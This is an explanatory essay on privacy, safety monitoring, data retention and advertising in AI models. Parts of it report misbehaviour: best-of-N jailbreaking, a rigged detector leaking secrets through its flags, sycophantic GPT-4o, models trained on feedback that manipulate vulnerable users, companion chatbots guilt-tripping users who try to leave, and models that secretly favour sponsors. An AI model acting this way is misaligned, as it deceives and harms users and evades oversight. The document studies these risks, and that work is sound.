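The technologist Daniel Kahn Gillmor wrote in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* that confidential cloud computing rests on "shaky foundations, especially against adversaries as powerful as Meta themselves". He made the full argument on the ACLU's blog, and recommends that people who want AI in their chats run it on their own devices. In *AI Assistants*, de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues take the more moderate view that TEEs are better than sending readable text to a server, but don't replace end-to-end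 encryption.

The critics' case is strong for messaging but much weaker for chat assistants, because it depends on what people would do otherwise. A WhatsApp user who asks for a summary of a family chat sends messages that Meta could not read to a machine that Meta might be able to break into. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a lump is already sending readable text to OpenAI, and would be better protected if that text went to a sealed server, even one that a determined company could defeat. Group chats raise a further problem, because one person can request a summary of messages that belong to everyone.

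## Safety monitoring, usage statistics and legal orders

A developer that seals its servers cannot read users' conversations, even when it may have good reasons to. Some customers use AI models to break into other companies' computers, and it is hard to improve a product without knowing roughly how people use it. Courts and governments may also demand access. Most private AI services therefore have exceptions, which can undo much of the protection that the hardware provides.

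### Attacks spread over many requests

The simplest safety check treats each request separately. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, examines the prompt and answer, and the service then discards both. This can catch someone who openly asks for ransomware. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described a harder case to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question might come from a person defending the company, but together they could be part of an attack.

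Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (an invented figure), an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Blocking the attacker after ten attempts would cut this to about 10%, but the system would need a record of the earlier attempts to do so.

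Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day storage of prompts and answers for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Businesses with zero data retention (ZDR) contracts had to turn retention on before they could use the new models. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their chats.

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored text. If an automated system flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that reviewers can't alter records the access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a two-year limit for flagged conversations.

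The safety case for this rule is strong. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains something. Keeping the text rather than just a classifier's score lets investigators search old conversations when they learn of a new kind of attack, and helps them tell a criminal from a security researcher. But a month of text from banks and hospitals is worth stealing, and a single mistake can expose it to a thief, as happened with Together AI's saved prompts.

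### The customers' objections

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, would not run its verified tests because they would have exposed its private questions. Regulated companies also had legal difficulties. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company that lets another firm store its data may have to notify all its customers and update their contracts. Strict rules also govern who may read material such as legal advice and drug-safety reports.

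Anthropic had written in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not follow. A week later, on 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR for its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system for detecting misuse across several requests. The Wall Street Journal interpreted this as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

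On 1 September Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), designed with more than 100 customers. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable without retention. OpenAI began rolling out PSP on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. By early December, Anthropic's documentation listed EFS as available.

As with sealed inference, businesses that had been withholding their data got these protections first. Neither scheme covers the ordinary ChatGPT or Claude plans, so someone who uses one of those plans to ask about a lump on their neck is still under the older arrangement.

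### Who holds the text and the keys

With PSP, a ZDR customer keeps its prompts and answers in storage that it controls. Automated software looks for patterns across them and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of any suspected misuse. OpenAI's staff use this information to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer can choose to share the text with them to appeal or to help an investigation.

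EFS also keeps text in the customer's cloud account, but sends the flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Wells Fargo said in Anthropic's announcement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Customers have to turn on each part of EFS, including their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Some features don't work with EFS. For example, customers who turn off human review by Anthropic can't submit new batches of requests for later processing.

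| Arrangement | Where the text is stored | What the developer's staff may see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day retention | With Anthropic or, on some platforms, the cloud company | Flagged conversations |
| Anthropic, EFS with every option on | The customer's cloud account | No text in routine monitoring |
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | Storage the customer controls | The category and severity of an alert |
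| OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted | No text unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep flagged text | Flagged text |

The last two rows matter even to customers that have chosen ZDR. In its API documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer after notifying that customer in writing. It can make this change for Safety Retention only if it considers the change reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A company facing a serious attack needs some power like this, but the power also lets OpenAI weaken its commitment to one customer at a time, which non-targetability is meant to prevent. The customer's main protection is the notice, which gives it a chance to stop using the model.

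Customer-held keys offer limited protection because software has to decrypt text before checking it for misuse. According to Anthropic's help page on customer-managed keys, a business can create a key in its own cloud account and let Anthropic use it. The cloud provider's audit log records each use, so the customer can see that Anthropic's software used the key, but not what the software did with the text. If the software scans conversations every day, an improper reading could look the same in the log as a routine scan.

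A key also protects only stored text, so neither EFS nor PSP is a substitute for sealed hardware.

### How much a flag reveals

Suppose a detector can report 16 categories of misuse at 4 levels of severity (these numbers are invented). This makes 64 possible flags, or 2⁶, so each flag can carry up to 6 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. An honest detector would usually reveal less because some flags are much more common than others.

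A detector rigged to leak private information could encode it in its flags. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, so six flags could transmit one, and anyone looking at them would see only six alerts. Even a single flag could reveal to the developer whether a customer was planning a merger. Limiting what the detector can report is therefore not enough, and someone also has to check how it selects each flag.

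One way to allow this is to run the detector inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), so that an attestation identifies its code, and let outsiders examine that code. Tetali proposes using attestation and encryption for safety checks, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Publishing a detector also helps attackers, who could run it on their own machines and rewrite their prompts until it no longer flagged them.

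A developer could instead show the classifier only to independent auditors and publish a small program that limits its output. If that program allowed two flags a month for each customer, a dishonest classifier could send at most 144 bits a year through the flags' contents. That is enough for four phone numbers but far too little to copy conversations. But the limit would weaken safety, because an attacker could trigger two minor flags and then continue without being flagged for the rest of the month.

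OpenAI promised a technical white paper on PSP for September, and its documentation now refers customers to one. Gogia considers the design feasible and thinks verifying it will be the hard part. In August, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted that neither company had published an independent audit of its design, and that a system may be able to read text even when employees can't.

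Flags can also outlast the text they describe. Under ZDR agreements, Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results but doesn't normally store the prompts. A customer reviewing such an agreement should ask how long the developer keeps the results and what they contain.

### False alarms and images of abuse

Most attacks are rare, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 belong to attacks. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and 90 real ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct. (These figures are also invented.)

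Somebody then has to separate the two. EFS gives this job to the customer, which works well if a thief has stolen an employee's password, because the customer wants to catch the thief, but badly if the customer is the attacker. PSP lets OpenAI act against such a customer, but OpenAI's staff have to decide based on a label. An innocent customer can clear its name by handing over the conversation, and may feel forced to if it would otherwise lose access to the model.

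OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material when customers upload them. If the classifier finds a possible match, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, even under ZDR or PSP. American law requires online services to report apparent abuse material that they discover but does not generally require them to search for it, so OpenAI does this scanning by choice.

There is a good case for this exception, since the harm is severe and a false report that no person checked could ruin someone's life. But mistakes still happen. In 2022 The New York Times reported that Google had closed a father's account over photographs he had taken of his son for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account.

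An exception made for one purpose can also be extended to others. In 2021 Apple announced a plan for iPhones to compare photos bound for its iCloud storage with a list of known abuse images. Critics objected that governments could demand other additions to the list, such as political images. Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. A public log would help if it covered the list or classifier as well as the program that uses it, because outsiders could then at least see that something had changed.

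### Statistics with added noise

Developers also want to learn from ordinary use, such as by counting how many people ask about loans or finding which questions the model answers badly. But exact statistics can expose individuals. If a dashboard shows that 41 of a firm's employees have asked about bankruptcy, and the number rises to 42 just after someone new joins, the firm can guess who asked.

Anthropic's Clio, which it described in December 2024, uses Claude to summarize conversations and group them by topic, then hides groups that are too small. This makes it harder to pick out individuals but puts no mathematical limit on what the results reveal. Differential privacy does, by adding random noise so that the published result would have been almost as likely if any one person's data had been different. A procedure M satisfies it if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's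 data, and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails, so when δ = 0, the limit always holds.

A standard method at ε = 1 adds noise that changes a count on the firm's dashboard by about one person on average, and by less than three people 95% of the time. The 42 might appear as 41 or 44, but a change that small would be unnoticeable in a count of 100,000 people.

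Suppose the firm had thought there was a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that the new employee would ask about bankruptcy. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the published count can multiply those odds by at most 2.718. The new odds are then at most 2.718 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%. This limit holds even if the firm knows what everyone else asked. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

| ε | Highest belief after seeing the result, starting from 1% |
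|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.9% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 99.6% |

These losses add up. If the developer publishes ten such counts about the same people, each with an ε of 1, the total can reach 10, which offers very little protection. A company's claim to use differential privacy therefore means little unless the company also states the value of ε, the period it covers and whether the guarantee protects a person or just one message.

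Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about a group. If most of the firm's employees have asked about bankruptcy, the dashboard will show that, and an observer may suspect that the new employee has too.

The developer usually collects the exact data first and adds the noise itself. The noise limits what readers of the statistics can learn, but the developer still has the original data, and users have to trust that it added any noise. A developer that chose or saved the random numbers used as noise could also subtract them.

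One solution is for each user's phone to add noise before sending anything. For a yes-or-no question at ε = 1, the phone can send the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. The developer can correct for this across many users, but with 10,000 users the total is still typically off by about 100 people, compared with one or two when the developer adds the noise centrally.

A TEE can provide the accuracy of the central method without giving the developer the exact data. In 2025 Google described such a system for the Recorder app on its Pixel phones. If a user has agreed to help improve the app, the phone encrypts transcripts and sends them to a TEE. A language model there sorts them by topic, and the TEE releases only noisy totals. Google publishes the code, so outsiders can check that it adds the noise. The system still depends on the TEE's hardware, which is vulnerable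 to an operator with an interposer.

Google trained VaultGemma, a small open-weight model released in September 2025, with differential privacy (ε of at most 2, δ of about one in nine billion). The guarantee covers each stretch of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 words, rather than each person, so someone whose details appear in many places gets much weaker protection. The noise added during training also made the model less capable, and Google compared its performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The published weights don't prove that Google added the noise as described, so here too users rely on the developer's account.

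### Orders to hand over data

In May 2025 a judge in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including chats users had erased. OpenAI objected but had to comply, and its duty to preserve new logs ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute. A second judge upheld this order in January 2026.

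OpenAI's deletion policy may have been sincere, but OpenAI was not the only party that could override it. Zero data retention (ZDR) customers were unaffected because, according to OpenAI's account in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, the company had never had their data. In an announcement published by the Cloud Security Alliance, OpenPCC's promoters likewise argue that prompts "must not be stored at all" if they are to be safe from subpoena.

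EFS and PSP move the stored text but do not get rid of it. A court can order the customer to produce it, and a small business may be less able to fight the order than OpenAI is. It is less clear whether someone suing the developer could obtain logs on a customer's servers. In American civil cases, a company must produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and a plaintiff might argue that a developer controls logs its software is allowed to read. Neither company had addressed this question by late August.

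If a developer deletes unflagged text after 30 days, investigators will find at most the last month of it, but a preservation order can stop deletions from then on. A sealed server that keeps nothing and has no remote login has no deletions to stop, so the developer would have to write new software to preserve anything. A court order to do that would demand much more than an order to stop deleting.

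### Orders to change the code

Apple faced an order of that kind in February 2016. The FBI had an iPhone that belonged to the employer of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple had already handed over the backups on its servers. But the phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes and imposed growing delays between guesses.

A judge ordered Apple to write a version of its operating system without the limits on guessing passcodes. The FBI needed Apple's help because the phone would run only software that Apple had signed. Without the limits, a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes, at 80 milliseconds per guess.

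Apple refused, arguing that the government had no authority to make it weaken its own product. The Justice Department said it wanted access to one phone, under a court order, in a terrorism case. In March the department withdrew its request after an outside party helped the FBI unlock the phone, so the courts never settled the question. A few weeks earlier, a judge in New York had rejected a similar request about another iPhone.

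The case shows a disadvantage of controlling updates. Apple's signing key protected users from impostors, but it also made Apple the only company worth ordering to break in. A company that can approve new software overnight lacks the protection that a time lock gives Schelling's bank manager, who can't be forced to override it.

Britain made a broader demand in January 2025. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection encrypts most of a user's iCloud data, including backups, with keys stored only on the user's devices. The Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide a way to access this data for users anywhere in the world. British law generally forbids companies from revealing such orders. In February, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and said existing users there would have to turn it off.

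In August the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new order, this time limited to British users.

Not storing user data gives a company little protection against an order like this, because the government can ask the company to start collecting it. A public log makes such a change harder to hide. Apple, for example, would have to log any change to Private Cloud Compute's software. A government might order Apple to delay publishing the binary, but the log would still show an unexplained entry.

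Non-targetability has a less certain effect. If a company can't weaken protection for one suspect without weakening it for everyone, a court may find an order to do so disproportionate. But Britain's first demand suggests that some governments will ask for access to everyone's data anyway. A government could also order whoever holds the machines to attach an interposer, or order a chip maker to hand over its signing keys. Neither order would require a software change or a new entry in the log.

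## How an assistant can exploit attention

Courts, governments and safety teams mostly want to know what users have written. A developer can also profit from what its assistant tells users, and most ways of doing this don't require keeping records on those users.

| Route | What the developer must control | Does it need stored data? |
|---|---|---|
| Ads beside answers | The screen and the system that picks ads | No, the current conversation is enough, but past chats improve targeting |
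| Paid influence inside answers | The model's instructions or training | No |
| Training on approval or time spent | Training, and the choice of which version to release | Yes, but it can come from other users |
| Emotional pressure to stay | The model's instructions or training | No |
| Using memory to find a person's weak points | The memory and the model's instructions | Yes, unless the person reveals the weakness in the current conversation |

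These practices are not always exploitation. Someone who picks a free plan knowing it carries clearly marked ads has more or less agreed to them. The later routes are harder to agree to because people seldom know about them.

### How ChatGPT selects ads

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, to American adults on its Free and $8-a-month Go plans. By October the ad program had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

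In ChatGPT, one system writes the answer and another chooses the ad. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* explains that the second system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries, then looks for matching ads. A separate language model proposes candidate ads, filters remove those that break the rules, and an auction decides the placement and price.

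The auction weights each bid by relevance, and the runner-up's bid affects what the winner pays, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). In a simple version with invented numbers, one lender bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.5, for a score of 2. A second bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, for 2.4. The second lender wins and pays $2.50 a click, the lowest bid that would have matched its rival's score.

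Neither lender can pay to change the answer, but OpenAI could still profit from changing it, even with a separate program handling the ads. Suppose OpenAI tested two versions of its chat model and released whichever brought in more money. If that version nudged more conversations towards shopping, advertising would have shaped the answers without any advertiser having access to the model. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, but outsiders can't see how it chooses between versions.

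### Which pledges have held

In 2024 OpenAI's Sam Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). He described ads as a last resort, which was more a preference than a promise. OpenAI made firmer commitments in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published a few weeks before the ads launched.

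| Company | Earlier statement | Later conduct | Has it held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ads will not influence answers | Ads run on separate systems and appear outside the answer | Apparently, but outsiders can't check |
| OpenAI | No ads near "sensitive or regulated topics" | Ads can appear near some medical, legal and financial advice | Only partly |
| OpenAI | There will always be a way to avoid ads | Higher paid plans have none, and free users can accept lower limits instead | Yes |
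| OpenAI | No optimizing for time spent | OpenAI still makes this promise | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Claude will remain free of ads | No ads | Yes |
| Google | No current plans for ads in the Gemini app | No documented ads in the app as of May 2026 | Yes, but it was not a promise |
| Meta | No comparable pledge | It uses AI chats to target ads | Not applicable |

In April, within three months of the launch, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default where people were seeking medical, legal or financial advice, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies*. It still excludes conversations it considers sensitive, and has made some of those exclusions more explicit. Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* compared archived versions of the policy and found that OpenAI had added personal health conversations to the list. The current rules also exclude conversations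 about serious financial hardship. Approved American lenders can advertise personal loans, so whether a question about borrowing brings up an ad may depend on how worried the user sounds.

OpenAI published these changes, but Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) points out that the company left the original promise in its launch announcement even while updating that page for other reasons. The article also reports a July test by SE Ranking, which sells ad tracking, in which ChatGPT showed ads on 28.7% of the commercial prompts about healthcare. These were shopping questions, not personal health conversations, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rules.

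Targeting has also become more precise. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) mentioned guardrails against narrow targeting. By August, OpenAI was offering custom audiences, which usually let advertisers target lists of people they already know. It had also introduced tools that let advertisers' websites report what people do after clicking an ad. OpenAI says advertisers still receive only totals.

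OpenAI's June 2025 privacy policy stated that the company did not process personal data for "targeted advertising", as state privacy laws define the term. Those laws generally define it as advertising based on a person's activity on other companies' sites and apps, so an ad based only on a ChatGPT conversation could fall outside the definition. Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI’s Privacy Policy and Ads Principles seem at odds* therefore goes too far in arguing that following the policy fully should have ruled out advertising. But a user who read the policy without looking up the definition would have expected more protection than it gave.

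The pledges also left room for new kinds of ad. OpenAI reserved the right to add formats and ways for businesses to interact with users, which Battelle, in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026), called a "wide open hole". By July, OpenAI was testing ads that open a conversation with an advertiser's own AI agent, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Business Agent Conversation Campaign Type* (2026). An advertiser's agent can therefore try to sell the user something in a similar-looking chat without OpenAI breaking its promise about ChatGPT's answers.

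Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalize content and ads from 16 December. Users could not opt out, though the change initially excluded the European Union, Britain and South Korea. Meta also said it would not target ads using conversations about certain subjects, including health, religion and politics. Those rules would still let it use a question about a loan.

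Google had less need to put ads in its assistant because it could put them in its search engine. By December 2025, it was already showing them in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results. That month, one of its advertising executives denied that it had plans for ads in the Gemini app. Such a denial can be true when it is made, but it doesn't prevent a company from planning ads later.

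Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* makes the broadest pledge, ruling out both sponsored links beside conversations and advertisers' influence on answers. Anthropic can still change this policy, though it said it would explain its reasons if it needed to revisit it. In 2025 it reversed another policy, its default on training on consumers' chats. Keeping Claude free of ads costs Anthropic relatively little while it earns its money from businesses and subscribers. Anthropic also hopes Claude will handle purchases for users. It wants users to initiate these but did not expressly rule out taking a fee from the seller.

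### What advertising pays for

The case for advertising is that most people will not or cannot pay for an assistant. Eight dollars a month is a lot in many countries. Without another source of income, a company would probably give free users weaker models or fewer messages. OpenAI's ad-free option for free users has lower limits and fewer tools, so they can tell fairly clearly what they get in exchange for seeing ads.

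So far the ads pay for only a small part of the service. At the end of August they were earning $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. Ad revenue was therefore at most about a dollar per user per year, compared with $96 for the Go plan. Many users don't see ads, so the average is higher among those who do. Internal documents had projected that OpenAI would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026, according to NYU Stern's account.

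OpenAI has a strong incentive to earn more from each conversation. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculated that a click on a ChatGPT ad was worth about $0.26 to an advertiser who wanted the same rate of return as on Google search ads. One known account had paid $1.72 for one. A single account can't show that this price is typical, but if it is, advertisers will eventually pay less or demand ads that work better.

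Putting ads inside answers might satisfy them. According to Growl's *ChatGPT ads are coming*, The Information reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was exploring this, and that a question about mascara, for example, might produce an answer featuring the shop Sephora. OpenAI ruled it out three weeks later.

Anthropic argues that advertising tends to spread through a product once revenue targets depend on it, and that even ads kept separate from the assistant's answers give a company a reason to keep people talking. Subscriptions create a similar incentive, since people cancel services they have stopped using. But a flat fee also gives the company some reason to keep conversations short, because it pays for the computing power used in every answer.

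### Ads woven into answers

Models readily promote a sponsor when their instructions tell them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a gentle nudge led most of 23 leading models to recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper also tried to reproduce such results and tested ways for users to protect themselves. The most effective was a short request for a table, which cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models and to zero in two from OpenAI. Asking for a table is easy, but it helps only people who think to do it, and a developer could train a model to slant the table too.

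Users often fail to notice these ads. In its main experiment, with 179 participants, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested a chatbot that wove personalized product mentions into its answers. Some versions had a small "Sponsored" link in the corner, which people could click to see why they were getting the ad. According to *LLMAdBench* (2026), participants often missed the ads, sometimes preferred answers with undisclosed ads, and tried to change their ad settings by asking the chatbot. *Ads that Talk Back* also ran its system on 1,000 real ChatGPT prompts, and 433 of the answers mentioned the product, so opportunities for this kind of advertising are not limited to shopping.

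OpenAI reported in March that its ads had not affected its measures of users' trust. That is reassuring about ads people can see, but it would be much weaker evidence about influence inside answers, since people don't lose trust over something they haven't noticed. An ordinary ad blocker wouldn't remove ads written into an answer. Software would have to recognize the ad within the text and then rewrite the answer without it, as *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024) explains.

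AI agents that shop for people may make hidden influence more valuable. According to studies cited in *Ads for Agents* (2026), a "Sponsored" label makes an agent less likely to choose an item, while a model told to favour sponsors can conceal that it is doing so. An advertiser trying to reach an agent would then gain more by paying to have the agent instructed to favour its products than by buying a labelled ad. As of May 2026, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* identified no publicly documented service that auctioned space inside generated answers, so the evidence on such ads still comes from experiments.

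### Training on approval

Developers train assistants partly on scores from users or paid raters, which makes the assistants more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored well. People tend to like agreement and praise, so this training can teach assistants sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explained that the company had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in small trials seemed to like it and OpenAI had no test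 for sycophancy, so it released the update.

Sycophancy can be profitable even though no developer appears to have intended it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received sycophantic advice about a conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the advice as better and were more willing to use the model again. A developer that removes sycophancy may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't.

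Other developers have deliberately trained for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes how the companion app Chai trained a system to predict which replies would keep people talking, then used it to choose what the chatbot said. Conversations became up to 70% longer in tests on groups of 10,000 new users.

OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent would rule out Chai's method, but a company can keep that promise and still train for frequent visits. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users in OpenAI's trials had been more likely to return daily to the flattering version of GPT-4o. It also reported that in October the head of ChatGPT had set a target of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a target isn't proof of exploitation, because people also return to products that are useful, but flattery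 can help a company meet it just as usefulness can.

Whether an accidental side effect becomes exploitation depends on what the developer does after discovering it. OpenAI withdrew its update. A company that discovered the same problem and kept the model because it was popular would be exploiting users, even though no one had planned it. Fines and scandals can deter such a company, but they do little about a side effect nobody has noticed.

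Training a model to please users can have side effects that are very hard to notice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to win approval from simulated users, played by other language models. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the model learned to recognize them from what they wrote, and it manipulated them while behaving normally with everyone else. One trained model advised a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week. An auditor who looked at conversations with 20 random users would have a 67% chance of seeing none of the susceptible ones. Adding safety training or using a second model to filter the training data helped in some cases but made the manipulation subtler in others. Real people may react differently from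 simulated ones, but these results are a good reason not to judge a model by its average behaviour.

### Goodbyes and weak points

How an assistant responds when a user tries to leave is a good test of whose interests it serves. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) studied 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. The chatbots responded to about two-fifths of these farewells with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or writing as though physically holding them back.

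The researchers then tried these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective ones increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People kept chatting more from curiosity or anger than from enjoyment, and some tactics made them more likely to say they would give up the app. So a company that measured only the length of conversations might adopt a tactic that later drove customers away. One of the apps, Flourish, showed no manipulation, so companion apps can work without it. The study could not establish whether the other companies intended this behaviour or their models picked it up from training. Its findings may not apply to general assistants such as ChatGPT.

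None of this required stored data, since a chatbot can recognize a goodbye from the message itself. Memory could let a chatbot apply more personal pressure, but evidence is mixed on whether personal details make a model much more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual made little difference. But the tailoring used details such as age and political views, so the result may not hold for more sensitive ones, such as a fear of losing one's income.

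To protect users, a developer may also need to detect their fears. To keep ads away from someone in serious financial hardship, OpenAI's software has to recognize the hardship, and the same software could pick out people who might accept an expensive loan. OpenAI's policy forbids showing these people ads. Deleting their chat histories would not stop the software from finding them, because people can reveal their fears in the current conversation.

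## Technical limits on steering

Confidential inference can hide a question about a loan from the developer, but the developer's model still answers it. If the model favours one lender, running it inside sealed hardware does not reduce that bias. Limiting this kind of steering requires checks on what goes into the model, or ways for users to get round it.

### Keeping advertisers out of the answer

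OpenAI promises that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", but offers users no technical way to check. It can also revise its ad rules, and did so four times between March and mid-August 2026, according to Search Engine Journal.

Computer security has a precise version of this promise, called non-interference. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined it in 1982 for computers that handle secrets. A user without security clearance must get the same output whatever a user with clearance types in. For an assistant, the answer must stay the same whatever advertisers do. Let A(x, a, r) be the answer to a conversation x when the ad system holds data a, where r stands for the random numbers the model uses to choose among likely words. Non-interference requires that

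A(x, a, r) = A(x, a′, r)

for every conversation x, every r, and every pair of advertising inputs a and a′. If a lender joins, leaves or doubles its bid, every word of the answer must stay the same.

Nobody can check compliance with this rule by reading one answer, because the check requires comparing a run with ads to a run without them. If an answer recommends Lender A, the model might have written the same answer without any ads.

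A developer could enforce the rule with trusted execution environments (TEEs), although nobody appears to have built such a system for a public assistant. It might work like this:

1. The user's phone sends the conversation to a sealed server that runs the answering model. The server's only other inputs are the model's weights and a published system prompt, and it has no connection to the ad system.
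2. The server returns the finished answer.
3. The phone sends the conversation's topic to another sealed server, which holds the ads and picks one.
4. The phone displays the ad outside the answer, and leaves it out of the conversation history that it sends with the next question.

The phone checks both servers' attestations, and outside researchers check the published code for any route from the ads to the answer. The main weak points are the hardware, which an operator with an interposer can defeat, and the app, which the developer can update.

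*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) proposes a similar sequence without the sealed hardware. The model writes an answer with no ads, and a separate program then inserts ready-made ads between the sentences, leaving the model's wording and order unchanged. Advertisers bid on broad genres, so they never receive the user's question. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) instead puts the advertiser's text into the model's prompt and tells the model to connect the ad and the answer "very naturally", which makes non-interference impossible. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) describes a compromise that limits how far ads can shift the answer from what an ad-free model would write. A developer could then promise that ads have a small influence rather than none, but few users could judge what a given limit means.

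Keeping the ad out of the conversation history matters because ads in models' input can change their answers. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, describes how Mount Sinai researchers gave 12 models 33 clinical cases, with or without a clearly labelled drug ad just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four cases the share went from zero to 100%. The models often switched from one appropriate treatment to another, so a doctor reading a single answer would have had little reason for suspicion. In a sample of written answers, fewer than a third mentioned the ad.

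### Testing with paired runs

The Mount Sinai experiment is also a good template for testing non-interference. Suppose an auditor repeatedly asks an assistant where to borrow $10,000, with Lender A's ad campaign switched on in half the runs and nothing else changed. If the auditor can also fix the random numbers, the answers in each pair should be identical, and one difference reveals a leak. (Graphics chips sometimes add numbers in a different order, which can change a word, so this needs a mode that prevents such variation.)

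If the auditor can't fix the random numbers, answers will vary anyway, and the auditor has to compare how often the assistant recommends Lender A. Let p be that rate with the campaign off and q the rate with it on. To detect a real difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

runs. The table applies this to an assistant that recommends Lender A 35% of the time when the campaign is off.

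| Rate with the campaign on | Runs needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 47.6% | 240 |
| 40% | 1,500 |
| 36% | 36,000 |
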